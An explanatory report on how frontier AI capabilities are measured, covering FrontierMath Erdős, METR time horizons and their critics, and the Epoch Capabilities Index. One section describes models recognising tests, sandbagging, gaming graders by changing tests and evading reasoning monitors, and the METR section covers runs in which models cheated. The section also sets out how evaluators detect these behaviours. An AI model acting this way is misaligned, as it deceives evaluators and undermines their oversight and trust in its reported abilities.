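FrontierMath Erdős shows how repeated attempts help and where they stop helping. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so picking out the right attempt is easy. In the official run described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each of five models got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, without internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

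Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, it reportedly solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. The 172 attempts on 56 other problems all failed.

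Astra can solve a couple of the problems reliably and a few some of the time, but most seem to be beyond it at these budgets. If it instead had a 3% chance on every problem, about 24 attempts at each would be enough to solve half of them. Astra's score of five out of 68 also isn't comparable to the other models' zeros, because those models didn't get the extra attempts.

The official result needed a correction. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the official run, but the real cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The extra attempts, which cost roughly $200,000, therefore added only two new problems. The correction can't fully fix the result, because Astra was shown the wrong balance and may have spent its budget differently as a result.

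By 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's paper. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So the results at $300 per problem were far from the limit of what is possible, though this doesn't show that Astra could have found the same proofs with a bigger budget.

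### Ability without written reasoning

Some tests take the opposite approach and forbid the model from writing out any reasoning before it answers. The testers tell the model to answer immediately and check that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Whatever it can still do must come from what it learned in training and the calculations inside the network as it produces the answer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon in this mode at 15 to 40 minutes of human work, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that it would score zero on ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The testers added these because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the real benchmarks and the ordinary calculation gave two and a half hours, which they thought was too high.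 Astra might score above zero on the imaginary benchmarks, particularly those with two-hour tasks. When the testers instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated, they got about 9 minutes.

The ability is also uneven, which a single time horizon doesn't show. Without written reasoning, Astra got 89% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, but only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, another number puzzle. It seems to do well when it can recall knowledge and combine a few steps, but badly when it has to keep track of many steps in order.

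Memorised answers could explain some of the improvement over earlier models, but they are a poor explanation for why Astra also beats GPT-5.6 Sol on newly invented questions that chain several facts together. Adding counting numbers raised Astra's maths score, which suggests that extra computation helps even when the added text means nothing. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the network's design and how much from better training.

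### When a run can't be trusted

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra recognised the test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. To check whether it does, assessors can compare the runs where the model's reasoning mentions testing with the rest. They can also repeat a task with more realistic details. If the results change, the realistic version is the better guide.

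Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because it looks like inability. A model may be underperforming deliberately if it fails easy questions in a subject but passes harder ones, or if it does much worse on a dangerous topic than on a harmless one that needs the same skills. Assessors can also fine-tune the model briefly on correct answers. If its score rises by more than so little training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. Until assessors have ruled out deliberate underperformance, they should treat the original score as a minimum.

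A model can also inflate its score by gaming the grader, for example by changing the tests that its code has to pass. Assessors look for this by reading successful attempts and checking the answers a second way, and they normally count a pass obtained like this as a failure. It is better to make the trick impossible, but few kinds of work have a checker as strict as the proof checker in FrontierMath Erdős. That checker runs in a separate container that the model can't reach, and it accepts a proof only if the statement is identical to the original and the proof adds no assumptions.

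Several of these checks depend on reading the model's reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI says models in Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though its evidence comes largely from tests in which the models were told to try. A model that can do many minutes' worth of human thinking without writing anything down could also plan something that never appears in the transcript. Corrections can also introduce errors. METR warned in its 2024 guide to testing agents that testers who dismiss real failures as technical faults will overestimate the model.

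### What testers disclose

Most published evaluations leave out details a reader would need. Gringras and Salahshoor searched 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. They propose a 13-item checklist for authors.

Specialist testers do better. Epoch AI published the code and budget for FrontierMath Erdős. For a related set of open problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) lists the tools, the limit of 1 million output tokens and the four runs per problem. ARC Prize now plans to report labeled scores for both of its harnesses. AISI tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which extra tokens don't help models complete harder tasks.

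Developers disclose less about their most impressive results. OpenAI explained its ARC-AGI-3 settings in detail, but Epoch AI says AI companies have revealed little about the experiments behind their mathematical breakthroughs. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate or a cost per solution without data on the failed attempts.

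## Measuring ability by the length of task completed

A success rate applies only to the tasks it was measured on. If a model solves 60% of one benchmark and 30% of another, the second may just be harder, and an employer can't tell from either number how much work the model could do. METR's time horizon measures ability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Lee calls the chart of these horizons the most famous in AI. It shows that GPT-4 could do tasks of about 4 minutes with a 50% success rate in March 2023, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours at the same rate by February 2026.

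### How METR gets the number

As of January 2026, METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person about a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as pass or fail.

METR times contractors on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the task is rated at two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for those.

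According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers choose a harness using a small practice set, then run the AI system six times on each task in the main set. (Another METR post gives eight runs as typical.) Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the AI may have cheated, and several people review those. The runs should take about a day, but things break, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

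METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that METR fits for each system. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2 whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the horizon at any other success rate p, one turns the formula round:

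$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Some tasks are similar, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the margin of error, METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

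The horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

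### A worked example

On the original suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. Those two values are enough to recover the slope:

$$27 = 289\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.585$$

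With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. That is a gentle decline. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail about 5% of two-minute tasks and still pass about 30% of 20-hour ones. The 90% horizon follows from the same formula:

$$t_{0.9} = 289\left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{1/0.585} \approx 7\ \text{minutes}$$

The seven-minute figure for Opus 4.5 at 90% reliability comes from extending a curve with two adjustable numbers, and adds no evidence about how the model does at that level. It would therefore be a mistake to tell a manager that the model can safely take on any seven-minute job with a one-in-ten risk of failure. Results at one end of the curve can also change the reading at the other. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, points out in a list of limitations for METR (2026) that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a system's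 80% horizon.

In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical model is better than the real one, its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower everywhere.

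METR later found that its fitting program had been making all the curves too shallow, which also affects the 27-minute figure in the example. The method fails at still higher reliability. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, but Kwa estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be allowed to be broken. If 2% were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

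### From the 2025 paper to the 16-hour ceiling

METR published the method in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 73 new tasks. It also dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
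|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval) | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

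The models are the same in both columns, but the older ones' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, mainly because the tasks were different. These shifts alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their original values.

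On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its fitting program, which had included a penalty on steep slopes, a common way to keep statistical estimates from becoming extreme. For strong models, the penalty raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5's current horizon as about 4.9 hours, almost exactly the same as its original estimate.

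By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, accepts that the model was a big advance but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

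A few tasks can change such a result a lot. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research problems. Opus 4.6 passed one of these on every attempt, whereas Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised answers, so the model may just be very good at this kind of problem.

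This was already a worry when the best models had shorter horizons. Goel (2025, *How to game the METR plot*) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that the case for exponential progress rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other data. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't help in comparing two recent models.

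In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

### Three horizons for one model

In June METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR got the lowest figure by counting those runs as failures and the highest by counting them as successes. Discarding such runs normally gives a figure in between.

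None of these treatments is obviously right. A cheating run is a failure for a user who wants working software, because a program that passes its tests by cheating is useless to them. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and a tester looking for dangerous abilities would not want to assume it couldn't. Throwing out the cheating runs treats the remaining ones as typical, when a model probably cheats most on tasks it finds hard.

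The upper two figures are also far beyond the longest task in the suite, so they come from extending the fitted curve into a region with no data, where a few changed scores can move the crossing point by days. METR did not consider the results robust. The 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest figures is much larger than the gap between most successive models, so a horizon for a model that often cheats means very little unless the scoring rule is given.

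### The update of November 2026

METR replaced the old chart on 20 November 2026. The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, chosen for their relevance to AI research and development. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

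Accounts of the update put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. The horizon would grow a little more than fivefold in a year at the slow end of that interval and about fiftyfold at the fast end. The interval excludes the original paper's doubling time of seven months. It includes both of the faster doubling times from January, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024, so we can't tell from it whether progress has sped up again.

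The results were much weaker on work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

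A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs checkable answers, and nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is promising. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and said the poor results did not surprise him. A score of zero would be less bad if METR's researchers also rarely approved human colleagues' designs. Still, a suite containing only automatically scored tasks would have missed this weakness.

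### The people behind the times

Critics of the chart include Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about language models, and the writer Nathan Witkin. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One of his complaints is that METR based the human times on a very small and biased sample of its peers.

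The sample is small, with about four attempts per task. The contractors average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. METR asks them to be quick but pays by the hour, so some may have worked slowly. They also start each task without background knowledge, which makes them slower than someone who works on the same code every day. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster too.

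Other choices make the tasks look shorter. METR ignores failed attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. Kwa defends this on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but he accepts that counting these attempts would make the tasks look longer. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would add about another 25%.

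If the contractors uniformly take twice as long as a good engineer, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the doubling time. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two and its shortest ones not at all. If the measured horizon rose 10,000-fold, it would appear to have doubled 13.3 times but would really have doubled 12.3 times, so the true doubling time would be only about 8% longer. But between the GPT-4 of November 2023 and Opus 4.5, the measured horizon doubled only about six and a half times, so the same mistake would make the true doubling time 18% longer.

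METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that systematic errors in the times for the other 26 could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates were within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest listed times probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate by how much, he added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on this figure, because the same amount of added error sometimes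 had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

A reanalysis in November 2026 instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3. So Witkin's complaint about the human sample is a good reason to distrust a claim like "this model can do a 12-hour task", but a weak reason to doubt that horizons on METR's tasks have been growing quickly.

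People's failures can also make the AI look better. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, compares systems with the contractors' success rates instead of a fixed 50%. Its horizon is the longest task on which the AI is at least as reliable as the people, and it doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period. The comparison with people is sensible, but the result is fragile, because if two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small rise in one can move their crossing point a long way. The contractors' curve also includes the failures that Kwa thinks had little to do with task difficulty.

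### Tidy tasks

Witkin also criticizes the tasks, largely by quoting METR. In the original paper, METR acknowledged that a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Real software work often differs in all these respects.

In reply, METR mostly agrees and narrows the claim. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who knows the project, could do in two hours. It also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company in October 2026. METR's chart would have led a reader to expect far more, and Naam bases his argument in *The Most Important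 Charts in AI are Wrong* on such gaps.

The tidiness of the tasks could also affect the trend, because developers can train models on any task that a program can score. Kwa says METR would have to make more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do to avoid overstating real-world ability, and that this is hard. METR also picks tasks that current models can't do but that models might be able to do within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

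METR has looked for similar trends in other fields and found exponential growth there too. Horizons for maths are close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. In a comment on the site Transformer, which published an edited version of his essay, Witkin replies that these other tests share the same faults. He says that many of their human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and that AI companies train hard for all of the tests. He is right that the tests don't independently confirm the trend. But bad guesses about human times would not by themselves produce steady exponential growth, so only his argument about training threatens the trend.

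### The 50% bar

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Kwa says that some work, particularly where errors are costly and hard to spot, is worth automating only above 98% reliability. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if a system needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to sort out.

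The case for using 50% is statistical. Results near the middle of the curve determine it most precisely, and a few broken tasks distort the estimate less at 50% than at 99%. METR also found that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels, though it can't measure them.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, he says, and METR's horizon is for a task of typical difficulty. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, so a system averages 80% success only on much shorter tasks.

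Barry's results point in the opposite direction. He tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve, including a simple rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A rolling average includes both easy and hard tasks, so it should have revealed any tenfold overstatement. Moss's point applies to the gap between a typical task and the average over all tasks, but METR fits its curve to pooled results, which already include the hard tasks. Moss himself says the correction would shift forecasts by at most about a year, because it lowers all the horizons together.

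### Whether human time measures difficulty

This measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That is broadly true within METR's suite, but it can fail elsewhere. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

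Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve implies that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. They let the line bend:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here p is the probability of success, α is the ability of one AI system, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve joined from several pieces, and it can't fall as human time rises. All the systems share the same f and slope β. If f is a straight line, the formula is the same as METR's except for the shared slope.

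In a second version they used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers at the same time. This allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, related tasks to be hard or easy together, and repeated attempts to tend to agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one system on one task are all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

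The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task in this suite is hardly any harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Both versions predicted withheld results better than the straight line on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. The improvement came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the new and old curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that METR's human times are correct and its tasks are representative, so their analysis doesn't address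 Witkin's criticism.

Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's published horizons with their model's estimates of α, a system's ability based on its results on all the tasks. The two series were almost identical after rescaling. METR's numbers therefore seem to track the general software ability of these systems very well, even where they are wrong about the length of task that a system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth.

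They are more worried about tasks longer than 30 hours, where difficulty may not keep rising in proportion to the time humans need. If difficulty levels off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement could lengthen the time horizon from days to weeks. Real progress could look as if it had stalled if difficulty rises more steeply.

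## Putting many tests on one scale

METR can compare easy tasks with hard ones because it times people on them, but most benchmarks don't record how long people take. Testers also move on to new benchmarks as the old ones saturate, so an old model and a recent one may never have taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

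Examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory (IRT), which Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how fast scores rise as models improve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A program fits C, D and α for all the models and benchmarks at once, looking for the values that come closest to reproducing the known scores.

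### Comparing two models that share no test

Suppose model A took only an old test and model B took only a new one, but a third model, M, took both.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model M | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | – | 50% |

Turning the formula round gives the distance between a model and a test:

$$C-D = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}$$

If both slopes are 0.1, M is 13.9 points (ln(4)/0.1) above the old test and 13.9 points below the new one, so the new test is 27.7 points harder. A is level with the old test and B with the new one, so B is 27.7 points ahead of A.

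However, we can't tell from M's scores alone whether the slopes are equal. If the new test had a slope of 0.2, M would be only 6.9 points below it, and B's lead would shrink to 20.8 points. We could tell if a second model took both tests. If it scored 90% on the old test and 36% on the new one, the logarithm of its odds would be 0.81 higher than M's on both, so the slopes would have to be equal. Because real scores are noisy, linking the tests reliably requires many models that have taken both.

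Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero or unit, so whoever builds the scale has to set both by convention. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known scale of this kind. In mid-2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI runs some of them itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may report only flattering results, so Epoch AI tries to offset this by including scores that are published regardless of the result. The index ranks Google's models, and Google DeepMind paid for the research behind it and had staff among the co-authors. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check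 the calculation.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that starts with very wide ranges for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed scores likely. A model's ECI is its average capability across these weighted combinations, and the 90% interval leaves out the top and bottom 5%. The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, they vary by 6 around an expected 90%.

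A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable the model is. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so newer models don't automatically get higher ECIs.

To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20\,\frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

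The paper by Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Converting these scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150 puts o3 at 146.7, close to the 147.1 that Epoch AI later published. Those two models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed, and every other model's margin of error is the uncertainty in its score relative to theirs. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% better than GPT-5.

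### What a point means, and where the frontier is

A point is easiest to understand as a change in expected scores. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes. Epoch AI gives the first three rows below, and the last one follows from the formula.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
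|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

Near the middle of each test's curve, one ECI point corresponds to about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The same model can also be near the top of one test's curve and near the bottom of another's. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 142, and Epoch AI records scores of 78% on a mock AIME maths exam and 19% on FrontierMath.

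These are some of the models that set records, with values from Epoch AI and, for Gemini 3 Pro, from an earlier fit in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
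| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |

Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 on its scale in September 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the frontier may already be higher. Several models' uncertainty intervals overlap, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. Values on the scale also change slightly whenever Epoch AI adds data, even for models whose own test scores haven't changed.

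The top of the scale is the hardest to get right. When almost every model fails a new benchmark, its scores are all on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks than developers of closed models do. The index may therefore understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

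Developers can build private versions of the index, as Anthropic did by adapting Epoch AI's code to track its own progress. It used the result when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, according to two pages of third-party notes, *Epoch AI* and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public tests, so the link between them is weak, as in the example where only M had results on both tests. Anthropic's values are not comparable with the public ones, and outsiders can't recalculate them.

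### Abilities that one number hides

Describing each model with a single number works better than might be expected. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predictions with the real scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

The remaining errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the differences in scores. The first is close to the general index. He called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths.

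Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, even if its own general ECI is 155. A buyer who needs a model for one kind of work should look first at the index for that work, because a very specialised model can excel at its speciality and still get a low general score.

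Putting people on the same scale as models is harder. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and on VPCT, a test of simple visual physics, but score close to chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering of the tests by difficulty can fit both groups.

An extended version of the index from August 2026 therefore has four abilities per test-taker. The test-takers include groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. In outline, the formula becomes

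$$\text{score} = g + (1-g)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4}\lambda_k\theta_k - D\right)$$

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, each λ is how much the benchmark depends on the corresponding ability, and g is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on four-option questions. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one.

The four abilities that emerged were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and old-style question answering. The best models scored higher than every human group in scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind the experts. The science result mostly reflects broad recall. On a chemistry test in the set, the best model scored 81% and experts in the field scored 43%, but this is little evidence that the model is a better chemist.

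There is good evidence for more than one dimension, but only weak evidence for these particular four. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The builders had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and they biased the estimates toward placing each new model above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The four-ability version predicted withheld scores much better than a single scale did, but the comparison is a little unfair because the single scale had to fit people and models together, which it does worst.

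### Predicting scores from a few questions

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one big question, since many benchmarks publish only an average. One odd result is that splitting a benchmark into two halves would roughly double its weight. Where answers to individual questions are available, IRT can also make testing much cheaper, because it shows which questions are worth asking. The information that a question gives about a model's ability is

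$$I = \alpha^2\,p(1-p)$$

where p is the chance that the model answers correctly. This is highest at 50%. With equal slopes, a question the model has an even chance of getting right tells the tester about five times as much as one it gets right 95% of the time. An adaptive test uses each answer to update its estimate of the model's ability, then picks the most informative question to ask next.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions. They fitted a version with one general ability and several narrower ones to 55 of the models, tried it on the other ten, and repeated this with 20 random splits. After 16 questions, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. With 128 questions the error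 was still between 5 and 6 points, so most of the benefit comes from the first 16.

Questions also differ in the resources they take to run. One about a faulty data table takes about 60 times as much as one about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose questions by information per token, they needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reach the 7-point error.

This would be a good way to screen many models, but 7 points is too coarse to separate two that are close together. The savings also begin only after dozens of models have answered every question. The main results leave out reasoning models, which include most of today's strongest systems, though Krumdick and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that the method works for those too.

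### Whether every point is the same size

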